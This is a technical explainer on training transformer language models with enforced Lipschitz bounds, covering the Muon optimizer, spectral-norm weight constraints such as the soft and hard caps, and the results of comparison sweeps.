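# Transformer language models trained with enforced Lipschitz bounds

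## Sensitivity bounds, transformers and the Muon optimizer

A Lipschitz bound on a neural network limits how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. The bound holds for every possible input, including untested ones. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, ordinarily have no such bound. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), most of them at MIT, trained transformers of up to 145 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) while keeping a bound on the whole network throughout training. They did this by capping the size of every weight matrix after each step of the Muon optimizer. Their largest model with a small bound, 10, predicted text poorly, and matching an ordinary model's accuracy required a bound of 10^264.

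### Bounds and constants

A function f has Lipschitz bound K if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of a vector's size. For f(x) = 3x, the output moves exactly three times as far as the input, so 3 is a valid bound, as is any larger number. The smallest valid bound, here 3, is the Lipschitz constant.

Some functions have no Lipschitz bound. The slope of x² grows without limit as x grows, so no single K works for all inputs, as Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *LipsFormer*. But if x stays between −1 and 1, the slope never exceeds 2 in size, so the Lipschitz constant on that interval is 2. Limiting the inputs can therefore give a function a bound it would otherwise lack.

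Qi and colleagues note that computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so in practice no known method can do it for large networks. Researchers instead use the weights to prove an upper bound, called a certificate. Testing many pairs of inputs and recording the largest ratio gives only a lower bound, which can refute a proposed upper bound but cannot prove one.

### Measuring vectors and matrices

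Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying vectors by weight matrices. A matrix stretches a vector along a set of perpendicular directions, each by its own factor, and then turns the result. These factors are called singular values, and *Modular Manifolds*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains them this way. For example, a matrix with 3 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 3 and 0.5. It sends (1, 0) to (3, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 0.5), and stretches vectors in every other direction by a factor between the two. The largest singular value is called the spectral norm, which is 3 for this matrix.

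The spectral norm is also the matrix's Lipschitz constant when inputs and outputs are measured by Euclidean length. Because W is linear, Wx₁ − Wx₂ = W(x₁ − x₂). W stretches the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of its largest singular value, and a difference in the right direction is stretched by exactly that factor. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state the result for any linear layer in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

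Euclidean length grows with the number of entries, even when the individual entries are no larger. A vector of four ones has length 2, and a vector of 1,024 ones has length 32. The root-mean-square (RMS) norm removes this effect by dividing the length by √d, where d is the number of entries, so both vectors have norm 1.

Matrices need a matching measure. The RMS-to-RMS norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can increase RMS norm. For a matrix that takes d_in numbers in and gives d_out numbers out, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, give the formula

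‖W‖ (RMS-to-RMS) = √(d_in/d_out) × (spectral norm of W),

so an RMS-to-RMS norm of 1 corresponds to a spectral norm of √(d_out/d_in). Take the vector (3, 4), which has length 5 and RMS norm 5/√2 ≈ 3.54, and a matrix that writes it out four times: (3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4). The length has doubled to 10, and the matrix's spectral norm is indeed √(8/2) = 2. The RMS norm of the output is 10/√8 ≈ 3.54, the same as before. In RMS terms this matrix enlarges nothing, and its RMS-to-RMS norm is 1.

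A language model represents a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) with one vector per token. The max-token RMS norm of the sequence is the largest RMS norm among those vectors. If three tokens have norms 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, the sequence has norm 1.1. Newhouse and colleagues state their transformers' bounds in this norm, so a disturbance of size 0.1 to a single token counts the same as one of the same size to every token.

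### Combining bounds across layers

Two rules extend these bounds from single layers to whole networks. If f has bound K_f and g has bound K_g, then applying f and then g has bound K_f · K_g, because f enlarges a difference by at most a factor of K_f and g enlarges the result by at most a factor of K_g. The sum f + g has bound K_f + K_g, since in the worst case the changes in their outputs point in the same direction. Bernstein, in the MIT lecture slides *Metrized deep learning*, compares the approach to building with Lego, because once each brick has been characterized, the rules apply to any structure made from them.

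The simplest structure is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that alternates weight matrices with a fixed nonlinear function of each entry. Luo and colleagues give a Lipschitz constant of 1 for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smoother function common in language models. The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU MLP is therefore at most the product of its matrices' norms.

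The bound for the whole network is the product of the layer bounds, so it can grow quickly. With 24 layers, a bound of 1.1 per layer gives just under 10 for the network, a bound of 2 gives about 16.8 million, and a bound of 10 gives 10^24. Setting the layer bounds well below 1 doesn't solve the problem, because even at 0.9 per layer the product drops to 0.08, and the network's output can hardly change with its input.

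The product can also be much larger than the true constant. Suppose one matrix doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next matrix does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the rule gives a bound of 4, but applying both matrices returns every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The rule multiplies the largest stretch at each layer, even when different layers stretch different directions the most.

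### Why researchers wanted such bounds

One motive for enforcing a Lipschitz bound is robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Suppose the classifier's top score leads the runner-up by m, and each score has Lipschitz bound K. A disturbance of size δ can lower the top score by at most Kδ and raise the other by at most Kδ, so the answer cannot change while δ is below m/(2K). With a lead of 1, this limit is 0.05 for K = 10 and 0.0005 for K = 1,000. Newhouse and colleagues mention robot control as another setting where such a guarantee would help. Luo and colleagues review theory that also links the Lipschitz constant to generalization, in which a smaller constant gives a tighter bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data.

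Other reasons for bounding sensitivity concern changes to the weights. Sensitivity to weight changes is connected to sensitivity to input changes, because a change to an early layer's weights changes the input to later layers. Training is a long series of weight changes, and it can diverge if the network's output is too sensitive to them. Differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data, requires carefully measured noise. Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, changes each weight by a rounding error. In all of these cases, engineers could use a bound to work out beforehand the most the output could change.

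Before 2025, researchers had enforced Lipschitz bounds during training in MLPs, recurrent networks (which process a sequence one element at a time) and generative adversarial networks (in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones). Newhouse and colleagues identify LipsFormer, an image classifier, as the closest earlier work on transformers. Qi and colleagues built LipsFormer entirely from components with Lipschitz bounds, but they enforced the bounds at the start of training and did not constrain the weight matrices afterwards.

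### The parts of a transformer

A language transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks that alternate between attention and MLPs. Attention carries information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and attention outputs the average of the values under those weights. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of a query. The MLP works on each token separately. A residual connection adds each block's output to its input, giving x + block(x). After the last block, a matrix converts each vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns those into probabilities for the next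 token.

Residual connections and attention make it harder to bound a transformer. By the rule for sums, a residual connection around a block with bound K has bound 1 + K, so even a block with bound 1 doubles the total. Attention is a bigger problem because it multiplies queries by keys, and both come from the same input, so it behaves somewhat like x². Luo and colleagues report that standard attention has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs, though it has one when the inputs stay within a limited region.

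Large transformers can also become unstable during training, and earlier studies traced the problem to attention scores and output logits that grow too large. Engineers rely on three common stabilizers:

- Layer norm subtracts the mean from each token's vector and divides by the standard deviation, so that the next layer receives numbers on a standard scale.
- QK norm rescales the queries and keys to a fixed size before the dot product, which limits how large a score can get.
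- Logit softcapping replaces each logit z with c · tanh(z/c), which barely alters small logits and keeps every one between −c and c.

All of them act on activations, the vectors that pass through the network. Thinking Machines observes that normalizing activations is common, but normalizing weight matrices is much rarer in large-scale training.

### Validation loss and perplexity

Validation loss measures how well a model predicts text it did not train on. At each position, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model with perplexity N can be thought of as being as uncertain as if it were choosing among N equally likely tokens.

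A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 and a perplexity of 50,000. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its target, according to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), is a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 26.6. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, an increase of only 0.1 in loss raises perplexity by about 10%. Newhouse and colleagues report both loss and accuracy, the share of positions at which the model's most probable token is the right one.

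### How Muon updates a weight matrix

Training lowers the loss through many small changes to the weights. An optimizer computes each change from the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. AdamW has been the usual optimizer for language models for years. In *Muon* (2024), Jordan, Jin and colleagues introduced an alternative designed for weight matrices. Three of those colleagues, Newhouse, Cesista and Bernstein, later worked on the Lipschitz transformers. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), Muon doubles the compute efficiency of AdamW in language model training. Muon does not replace AdamW completely. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, assigns the matrices of the hidden layers to Muon and the embeddings and biases to AdamW.

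For a weight matrix W with gradient G, *NorMuon* (2025) sets out one Muon step as follows:

1. Add the new gradient to a decayed running total of past gradients, the momentum matrix: M ← μM + G, with μ somewhat below 1.
2. Replace M with a matrix O that has the same singular directions but singular values of about one.
3. Subtract a multiple of O from the weights: W ← W − ηO, where η is the learning rate.

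Step 2 is the distinctive part. Computing the singular values explicitly would be slow, so Muon uses matrix multiplications to change them indirectly. If X has singular values σ, then XXᵀX has the same singular directions and singular values σ³. A polynomial with only odd powers can therefore change all the singular values at once without changing their directions. Bernstein and Newhouse illustrate this with the cubic (3/2)x − (1/2)x³, which pushes any starting value between 0 and √3 towards 1. Applying it repeatedly to 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. Muon first scales M down so that no singular value exceeds 1, then typically runs five rounds of a similar procedure called Newton-Schulz iteration.

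Muon's original polynomial, 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, raises small values much faster than the cubic does but does not converge to 1. According to *Accelerating Newton-Schulz Iteration for Orthogonalization via Chebyshev-type Polynomials* (2025), the results fall between 0.7 and 1.2, which does not harm the optimizer's performance on small models. Very small singular values stay below this range, a limitation that *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* examines. After five rounds, a value of 0.0001 reaches only about 0.05. These small values don't matter for capping the weights, because the spectral norm depends only on the largest singular value.

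Every Muon step therefore has a spectral norm of about η, regardless of the gradient's size. Multiplying the step by √(d_out/d_in), as Newhouse and colleagues do in their larger experiments, gives it an RMS-to-RMS norm of about η for a matrix of any shape. Steps of this form also have a theoretical justification, because among all updates that stretch no vector by more than a factor of η, the one with every singular value equal to η reduces the loss fastest, to first order.

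AdamW divides a running average of each entry's gradient by the typical size of that gradient, which makes the entries of the update similar in size, roughly η each. The update's spectral norm still depends on the pattern of their signs. A 1,024 × 1,024 update whose entries all equal η has a spectral norm of 1,024η, but with random signs the norm is about 64η. AdamW does not determine which case arises, so Newhouse and colleagues offer no guarantee on weight norms for it. With Muon, the most that one step can add to a matrix's norm is known in advance, so they could calculate how much shrinkage would cancel it.

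## Holding each weight matrix below a fixed norm

Suppose a weight matrix W has norm at most σ_max, its weight ceiling, and a training step adds an update ΔW of norm at most η. By the triangle inequality,

‖W + ΔW‖ ≤ ‖W‖ + ‖ΔW‖ ≤ σ_max + η.

Because Muon bounds the norm of the update ΔW, one step can raise a weight matrix's norm above σ_max by at most η. If the optimizer follows every step with an operation that reduces any norm of at most σ_max + η to at most σ_max, the matrix stays within the bound throughout training. This holds for both the spectral norm and the RMS-to-RMS norm, provided the same norm measures the weights and the updates.

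### Weight decay under Muon

Weight decay multiplies a matrix by 1 − λη at every step, where λ is a small positive constant. Engineers normally use it as gentle pressure against large weights, but with Muon it sets a strict limit. Let w be the norm of the matrix. Decay reduces it to w(1 − λη), and the update adds at most η. The norm can grow no further once the two effects balance:

w(1 − λη) + η = w.

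Subtracting w from both sides leaves η = ληw. The learning rate η cancels, so w = 1/λ. The ceiling is 10 when λ = 0.1 and 1 when λ = 1.

Newhouse and colleagues credit this observation to Pethick, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs*, who reached it by a slightly different route. Write the update as ηO, where O has norm at most 1. The new weights are then

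(1 − λη)W + λη · (O/λ),

which is a weighted average of the old weights and the matrix O/λ. That matrix has norm at most 1/λ. If W does too, their average cannot have a larger norm. Without decay, Pethick and colleagues can guarantee only that the norm stays below the sum of all the learning rates used so far. Ten thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.02 would allow a norm of 200.

Chen, Li and Liu (2025) prove in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that if a matrix's spectral norm starts above 1/λ, each step of Muon with weight decay multiplies the excess by at most 1 − λη. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.1 that factor is 0.998, so a matrix of norm 30 loses half of its excess of 20 within about 350 steps. They also prove, under standard assumptions about the loss and the learning rates, that Muon with weight decay converges to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the loss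 while keeping the spectral norm at or below 1/λ. Anyone who trains with Muon and weight decay is therefore already bounding the spectral norm, even if they don't intend to.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) treats this ceiling as a defect. Its example is a loss equal to half the squared distance between W and a target matrix A. If A lies outside the ball of radius 1/λ, Muon with constant decay never gets arbitrarily close to it, and the paper proposes a scaled form of decay that removes the ceiling. Someone who wants a Lipschitz bound would keep the ceiling, because it limits the norm of W.

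A weight matrix reaches the worst-case norm of 1/λ only if the updates keep pushing in the direction that the matrix already stretches most. In small image classifiers that Newhouse and colleagues trained with Muon and weight decay, the norms of the hidden matrices stayed below 1/λ.

### Why AdamW gets no comparable ceiling

The equilibrium argument works in any norm in which the updates are bounded. AdamW's updates have roughly bounded entries, so the argument also bounds the entries of the weights. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) shows that if AdamW with weight decay λ converges, then under certain conditions on its settings, no entry of the final weights exceeds 1/λ in absolute value.

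A limit on a matrix's entries constrains its spectral norm only loosely. With λ = 0.1, entries could be as large as 10, and a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix whose entries all equal 10 has a spectral norm of 10,240, about a thousand times the maximum under Muon for the same λ.

The gap comes from the updates, whose spectral norm depends on the pattern of their signs. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (Jiang, Semenov and Stich, 2026) shows that for m × n updates with entries of 1 or −1, a simplified version of what AdamW produces, the norm is at least √max(m, n) and can reach √(mn). An operation strong enough to cancel the worst case would shrink the weights far too much at a typical step, while one tuned to a typical step would sometimes let the weight norm exceed its limit.

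### Seven ways to shrink a matrix

Weight decay lowers every singular value by the same proportion. Like Muon's iteration, it applies an odd polynomial to the singular values, in this case the simplest one, p(x) = (1 − λη)x.

The ideal operation would replace each singular value σ with min(σ, σ_max), lowering those above σ_max and leaving the others unchanged. A singular value decomposition would do this exactly, but it is unattractive to run at every step because it makes poor use of a GPU's matrix-multiplication hardware and typically needs 32-bit arithmetic (Cesista, 2025, *Fast, Numerically Stable, and Auto-Differentiable Spectral Clipping via Newton-Schulz Iteration*).

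Newhouse and colleagues compared seven operations that take less compute. The table shows what each does to a matrix whose singular values after a training step are 1.1, 1.05 and 0.2, when the ceiling is 1. Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, and u₁ and v₁ are its output and input directions.

| Method | Operation | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, λη = 0.1 | W ← (1 − λη)W | 0.99, 0.945, 0.18 |
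| Spectral weight decay, λ = 0.05 | W ← W − λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ | 1.045, 1.05, 0.2 |
| Spectral normalization | W ← (σ_max/σ₁)W | 1, 0.955, 0.182 |
| Projection to equal singular values | every σ becomes σ_max | 1, 1, 1 |
| Spectral hammer | W ← W + (σ_max − σ₁)u₁v₁ᵀ | 1, 1.05, 0.2 |
| Spectral soft cap, α = 0.159 | two cubic polynomials in turn | 1.000, 0.969, 0.200 |
| Spectral hard cap | σ becomes min(σ, σ_max), through the matrix sign function | 1, 1, 0.2 |

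Weight decay uses only the matrix itself and adds almost no computation, but a low norm limit requires strong decay. A limit of 1 means λ = 1, so at a learning rate of 0.1 every singular value shrinks by a tenth at each step. This includes values that were never near the limit, which the training updates then have to keep rebuilding.

Spectral weight decay lowers only the largest singular value, by a fixed fraction. The optimizer finds that value and its directions by power iteration. It starts from an arbitrary vector and multiplies it by W and Wᵀ in turn, which rotates it towards the direction that W stretches most. In the table, the top value drops from 1.1 to 1.045, but the matrix still has norm 1.05 because the second-largest value is unchanged. The formula doesn't include a maximum norm, so this method cannot enforce one that the user chose beforehand.

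Spectral normalization divides the whole matrix by its measured norm and multiplies by the ceiling. Researchers first used it in generative adversarial networks. Because it measures the norm at every step, it works with updates of any size, including AdamW's. It has two weaknesses. First, it shrinks even the singular values that were already below the ceiling, such as the 0.2 in the table, which falls to about 0.18. Second, the power iteration used to measure the norm approaches the true σ₁ from below. If it stops early, the divisor is too small and the matrix ends up slightly over the ceiling, by around 10% in the largest models that Newhouse and colleagues trained.

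Projection to equal singular values sets all of them to the ceiling. Muon treats its updates in a similar way. The resulting matrices, once divided by the ceiling, form a set called the Stiefel manifold, which gives the method its usual name. The projection enforces the ceiling, but it also prevents a matrix from stretching some directions more than others, and a network may well need to ignore part of its input. In the table, the smallest singular value grows fivefold. Cesista reports some preliminary evidence that this is too restrictive. Two-layer networks trained on addition or multiplication modulo 113 failed to generalize within 1,000 steps under this projection, but consistently succeeded under spectral normalization and under the hard cap.

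The spectral hammer finds a weight matrix's largest singular value by power iteration and sets it to the ceiling. In the example, it lowers 1.1 to the ceiling but leaves 1.05 unchanged. It can work when an update is concentrated in a few directions, which Newhouse and colleagues say is common with Adam, because few singular values then rise at once. Muon's updates are about equally large in all directions, so many singular values can cross the ceiling in one step, and the hammer lowers only one of them. It does not guarantee that the norm stays within the ceiling with either optimizer, although it was the only method that gave competitive results with AdamW.

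Both caps act on all the singular values in parallel, and neither requires computing σ₁. Newhouse and colleagues designed them for Muon and did not test them with AdamW.

### Deriving the soft cap

The spectral soft cap applies two polynomials in succession:

p₁(x) = x − αx³, then p₂(x) = x + αx³.

In matrix form, p₁ replaces W with W − αWWᵀW, and p₂ does the same with a plus sign, where α ≥ 0 sets the strength. p₁ lowers every singular value by α times its cube, and p₂ then adds back α times the cube of the reduced value. The two steps nearly cancel for small singular values, but p₁ reduces large ones noticeably, so p₂ adds back less than p₁ subtracted.

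The remaining task is to choose α. Suppose a singular value sits exactly at the ceiling. Weight decay, if there is any, lowers it to σ_max(1 − λη), and the worst possible update then adds η. The result is

k = σ_max(1 − λη) + η.

The soft cap must bring k back to σ_max:

(k − αk³) + α(k − αk³)³ = σ_max.

The cube expands to k³ − 3αk⁵ + 3α²k⁷ − α³k⁹. After multiplication by α, its first term cancels the −αk³ from p₁, which leaves a quartic equation in α:

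−k⁹α⁴ + 3k⁷α³ − 3k⁵α² + k − σ_max = 0.

The smallest α that satisfies this condition gives the weakest cap that still keeps the norm at or below σ_max, and any numerical solver can find it. If k is no larger than σ_max, which happens when σ_max is at least 1/λ, weight decay alone is enough and α can be zero.

Newhouse and colleagues prove that if a matrix starts with norm at most σ_max, there is a smallest α for which a Muon step followed by the soft cap keeps the norm at or below σ_max. The proof uses an equilibrium argument like the one for weight decay.

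The quartic has a solution between α = 0 and α = 1/k² whenever k > σ_max, because its left side is continuous in α and changes sign over that interval. At α = 0, the left side equals k − σ_max, which is positive. At α = 1/k², p₁ sends k to zero, so the left side equals −σ_max, which is negative.

This α handles the worst case, a singular value of k, and it also keeps the smaller singular values within the bound. An update of norm η raises each singular value by at most η, so after the step they all lie between 0 and k. If the soft cap is increasing on that range, it maps all of them to σ_max or below. It is increasing whenever k exceeds σ_max by less than about 30%.

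Take σ_max = 1, η = 0.1 and no weight decay, so that k = 1.1. The quartic becomes

−2.358α⁴ + 5.846α³ − 4.832α² + 0.1 = 0,

and its smallest positive solution is about 0.159. To check this, apply the two polynomials to 1.1. Its cube is 1.331, so p₁ gives 1.1 − 0.159 × 1.331 = 0.888. The cube of 0.888 is about 0.701, and p₂ gives 0.888 + 0.159 × 0.701 = 1.000.

p₁ reduces a singular value of 0.2 to 0.19873, and p₂ raises it back to 0.19998. A singular value of 0.5 ends at 0.498. Together the two steps shrink a singular value x by roughly 3α²x⁵, so halving x cuts the shrinkage by a factor of about 32. Spectral normalization would have reduced 0.2 to 0.182, a drop of 9% compared with about 0.01% here.

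### Tying the cap to the learning rate

Training schedules usually lower the learning rate towards zero, and α has to fall with it. Suppose the learning rate in the example drops to 0.001 while α stays at 0.159. The cap still removes as much from a given singular value as before, but an update can now add only 0.001. A singular value at 1 therefore shrinks until the cap removes no more than an update can add, which happens at about 0.42, less than half the intended ceiling. Solving the quartic again for η = 0.001 gives α ≈ 0.018, which moves the balance point back to 1.

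The recalculated cap is still somewhat too strong, because it is calculated as if every update pushes directly on the largest singular values. In the example with η = 0.1, the cap lowers a singular value of 1 to 0.936 even if the update leaves it unchanged. Newhouse and colleagues note that updates may align less with the weights late in training, in which case the norms drift slightly below the ceiling. The bound remains valid, but the weights are then smaller than it requires.

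The guarantee also depends on Muon's updates having the norm assumed in the calculation. Muon's original polynomial can produce singular values as high as 1.2. In that case, the weight-decay ceiling becomes 1.2/λ by Chen and colleagues' formula, and an α computed for η would be too small.

In their small experiments, Newhouse and colleagues dealt with this by switching to a polynomial whose output never exceeds 1. In the 145-million-parameter runs, they used coefficients that produce at most 1.14502 and added a further 5% to cover rounding errors. They therefore set the update norm in the solver to η × 1.14502 × 1.05, or about 1.202η. In the example above, this raises α from 0.159 to 0.168.

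### The hard cap

The spectral hard cap aims at min(σ, σ_max) itself. It starts from an identity for ordinary numbers:

min(x, β) = ½[β + x − (β − x) · sign(β − x)].

The product at the end is the absolute value of β − x. With β = 1, the formula gives ½(2.1 − 0.1) = 1 for x = 1.1 and ½(1.2 − 0.8) = 0.2 for x = 0.2.

A matrix version needs a matrix counterpart of the sign. Muon already computes one at every step, when it sets the singular values of its momentum matrix to about 1. The exact operation is called the matrix sign function, written msign. It is tempting to replace x with W and β with β times the identity matrix, but that fails because the identity need not share W's singular directions. Cesista avoids the problem by using msign(W) in place of the identity. Writing O = msign(W) and D = βO − W, the hard cap is

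½[βO + W − D · msign(D)ᵀ · O].

O, W and D have the same singular directions, so the formula reduces to the scalar identity in each direction. The formula calls msign twice, once for W and once for D. Cesista's first version of spectral clipping, which also allowed a lower limit on the singular values, needed three calls. Jianlin Su, on the blog kexue.fm, then derived the two-call version from the scalar identity, which he found with the help of the AI model Kimi. Cesista estimates that this version adds about 2.1% to the arithmetic of training a 140-million-parameter model.

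The weakness lies in the sign function, which the computer only approximates. Suppose both calls return 0.99 where they should return 1. A singular value of 0.2, with a ceiling of 1, then comes out as

½(0.99 + 0.2 − 0.79 × 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.208.

The hard cap's approximation error of 0.008 hardly matters while each update can add 0.1 to the norm. Once the learning rate falls to 0.001, the error is eight times as large as the update, and it recurs at every step. Newhouse and colleagues give this as the hard cap's drawback, because its approximation is fixed and errors can compound as the learning rate approaches zero. The soft cap avoids the problem because its α shrinks along with the updates.

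Nesting one sign call inside another increases the error for very large inputs, because the outer call amplifies the inner call's errors. Cesista tested random 1,024 × 4,096 matrices with a ceiling of 1 and found that the nested formula began to fail once the input's spectral norm reached about 100. A weight matrix that the optimizer caps after every step never gets that far above its ceiling, but a raw gradient can. For such cases, he gives an alternative that places W and its transpose in a larger matrix and calls msign once. This kept the norm within the ceiling in all his tests and adds roughly 6 to 8% to the arithmetic used in training.

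He also combines the hard cap with weight decay, leaving singular values below a threshold β unchanged and moving those above it a fraction λ of the way down to β. If the optimizer takes its step before shrinking the matrix, the equilibrium norm is β + η(1 − λ)/λ. For β = 1, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, this bound is 1.1, and it tightens to 1 as the learning rate falls, without retuning. Ordinary weight decay would need λ = 1 to reach the same bound.

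### Moving along the surface, and capping the updates

All seven methods let the optimizer take its step first and repair the matrix afterwards. Thinking Machines, in its September 2025 essay on modular manifolds, objects that if a step leaves the permitted set and the repair pulls it back, the distance actually travelled no longer equals the learning rate. The essay proposes manifold Muon, which keeps all singular values at exactly 1 and chooses steps that run along the surface of such matrices. For a gradient G, each step does the following:

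1. Search for an auxiliary matrix Λ that makes the coming update tangent to the surface, meaning that to first order it changes no singular value.
2. Compute the update A = −η · msign(G + 2W(Λ + Λᵀ)).
3. Add A to W.
4. Replace W with msign(W), to remove the small error that remains because the surface curves.

That last correction is tiny because a tangent step with η = 0.1 can raise a singular value from 1 only to √1.01, or about 1.005, whereas an ordinary Muon step of the same size can raise it to 1.1. In a small test, a three-epoch run on the image dataset CIFAR-10, manifold Muon reached higher accuracy than AdamW but took longer per step, mainly because of the search for Λ.

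Like projection to equal singular values, Manifold Muon constrains weight matrices rigidly, and this seems to work better in some layers of a language model than in others. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* tested Manifold Muon in GPT-2 pretraining alongside another constraint called DGram. The best tested combination kept singular values equal in the attention layers and used DGram in the MLPs. Swapping the two constraints made training diverge.

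A less rigid constraint fixes only each matrix's largest singular value (its spectral norm) and lets the others take any value up to it. As *iMuon* (2026) describes it, the spectral sphere optimizer applies this constraint and finds the best step by searching over a single number instead of a whole matrix. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) reports that the optimizer reaches a lower loss than Muon and that its best learning rate changes less as models get wider.

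The other variant caps the updates and relies on weight decay to limit the weights. Jiang and colleagues' version, SPECTRA, works with AdamW and similar optimizers. It replaces each singular value x of the update with x/√(1 + x²/c²), which barely changes values well below c and never exceeds c. With c = 10, a value of 2 becomes 1.96 and a value of 100 becomes 9.95. This gives AdamW the bounded update it lacked, so the equilibrium argument applies and limits the norm of a square weight matrix to c/λ. In a language model with 780 million parameters, SPECTRA lowered AdamW's validation loss from 2.608 to 2.582, while AdamW alone reached 2.590 with 20% more steps. The recommended settings, c = 10 and λ = 0.1, put the ceiling at 100. That is loose if the goal is a small Lipschitz bound, since the bounds of successive layers multiply, but Jiang and colleagues wanted stable training and lower loss.

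## Which optimizer and constraint give the best accuracy for a given bound

Tightly limiting the size of a network's weights makes it less sensitive but also restricts what it can compute, so accuracy tends to fall as the bound tightens. To see which optimizer and constraint lose the least accuracy, Newhouse and colleagues trained about 2,400 small networks. Roughly 1,600 were MLPs that classify images, and 800 were transformers that predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time.

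### How the sweeps worked

The MLPs had three layers, a width of 256 and ReLU nonlinearities. They were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, for 50 passes through the training images. The grid paired AdamW with five constraints: weight decay, spectral weight decay, spectral normalization, projection to equal singular values and the spectral hammer. Muon was paired with the same five, plus the soft and hard caps. Each pair was tested at 16 learning rates and seven to ten constraint strengths.

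The transformers had about 2 million parameters in three blocks. Their grid was smaller and covered weight decay and spectral normalization under both optimizers, the hammer under AdamW only, and the soft cap under Muon only. The ceilings ran from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2.

After each run, Newhouse and colleagues computed a Lipschitz bound from the trained weights. For a ReLU MLP with three weight matrices, the bound is the product of the matrices' RMS-to-RMS norms. The transformer's bound takes a longer calculation because of attention and residual connections. To plot each method's frontier, they sorted its runs into bins by bound and kept only the lowest validation loss in each bin.

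Loss is a better measure than accuracy for comparing methods at a given Lipschitz bound. Dividing a classifier's logits by L reduces its bound from L to 1, as Newhouse and colleagues note, citing Béthune and others. The highest logit stays the highest, so accuracy does not change. But the probabilities become flatter, and if the classifier is reasonably accurate, dividing by a large enough number raises the loss. A frontier of accuracy against bound could therefore make a method look better merely because it produces small logits.

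### Muon against AdamW

With either weight decay or spectral normalization, networks trained with Muon reached the same loss as those trained with AdamW, but at a lower Lipschitz bound. This was true on both the image data and the Shakespeare text. On each dataset, the network with the lowest loss had an enforced bound, so at this scale the constraint did not have to raise the loss.

Newhouse and colleagues suggest that Muon's advantage comes from the strict ceiling that weight decay imposes under Muon. That could explain the result for weight decay but not for spectral normalization, which enforces its ceiling under either optimizer. With spectral normalization, Muon must be finding better weights under the same kind of ceiling. Part of its advantage is probably that it trains these networks better in the time allowed, and the sweep cannot separate this effect from the effect of the ceiling.

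Muon alone does not keep weights small. *Musec* (2026) tracked spectral norms while training a medium-sized NanoGPT model on web text at a learning rate of 0.2. The norms reached 300 to 400 under plain Muon, but stayed below 10 with either SPECTRA, which caps the updates, or the paper's own clipping method. Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, offers an explanation. If normalization layers keep the scale of a weight matrix from affecting the loss, the gradient shrinks as the matrix grows, which slows further growth under plain gradient descent. Muon discards the gradient's size, so its updates do not shrink in this way. In this idealized setting, the overall size of the matrix grows with the square root of the number of steps under Muon, but only with the fourth root under plain gradient descent.

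The comparison between optimizers has some weaknesses, though not all of them favour Muon. In the MLP sweep, the spectral normalization ceilings ran from 2 to 8 under AdamW and from 4 to 10 under Muon. If all three matrices sit at the ceiling, the bound is the ceiling cubed, so it ranges from 8 to 512 for AdamW and from 64 to 1,000 for Muon. AdamW did worse even though its range included tighter bounds. The learning rates also had to differ, because the same learning rate produces a different step size in each optimizer. For the transformers, Newhouse and colleagues ran preliminary tests to find ranges that contained the best learning rate.

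Only the best run in each bin is kept, so a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky result, but Muon did not win by having more runs than AdamW. The listed settings give each optimizer 160 MLP runs with weight decay and 112 with spectral normalization. For transformers, AdamW had 160 runs with weight decay to Muon's 120, and 176 with spectral normalization to Muon's 132. (These settings imply 896 transformer runs in total, more than the 800 reported.)

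Every MLP used the same random seed, so the sweep can't show how much results vary between seeds. Muon's advantage appeared with two constraints, two architectures and two datasets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Small gaps between neighbouring curves are much less reliable.

### The seven methods under Muon

Newhouse and colleagues next compared the constraints using only the MLPs trained with Muon. They wanted a method that lets the user choose a bound before training, stays within it throughout, and performs at least as well as ordinary weight decay. The table shows the most accurate run for each method. The third column describes the norm of the hidden weight matrix during training.

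| Method | Ceiling | Norm during training | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 10 (λ = 0.1) | below the ceiling | baseline |
| Spectral weight decay | none | no ceiling to meet | within 4% of baseline |
| Spectral normalization | 6 | at the ceiling | within 1% |
| Projection to equal singular values | 5 | at the ceiling | within 4% |
| Spectral hammer | 4 | above the ceiling | within 4% |
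| Spectral soft cap | 6 | below the ceiling | within 1% |
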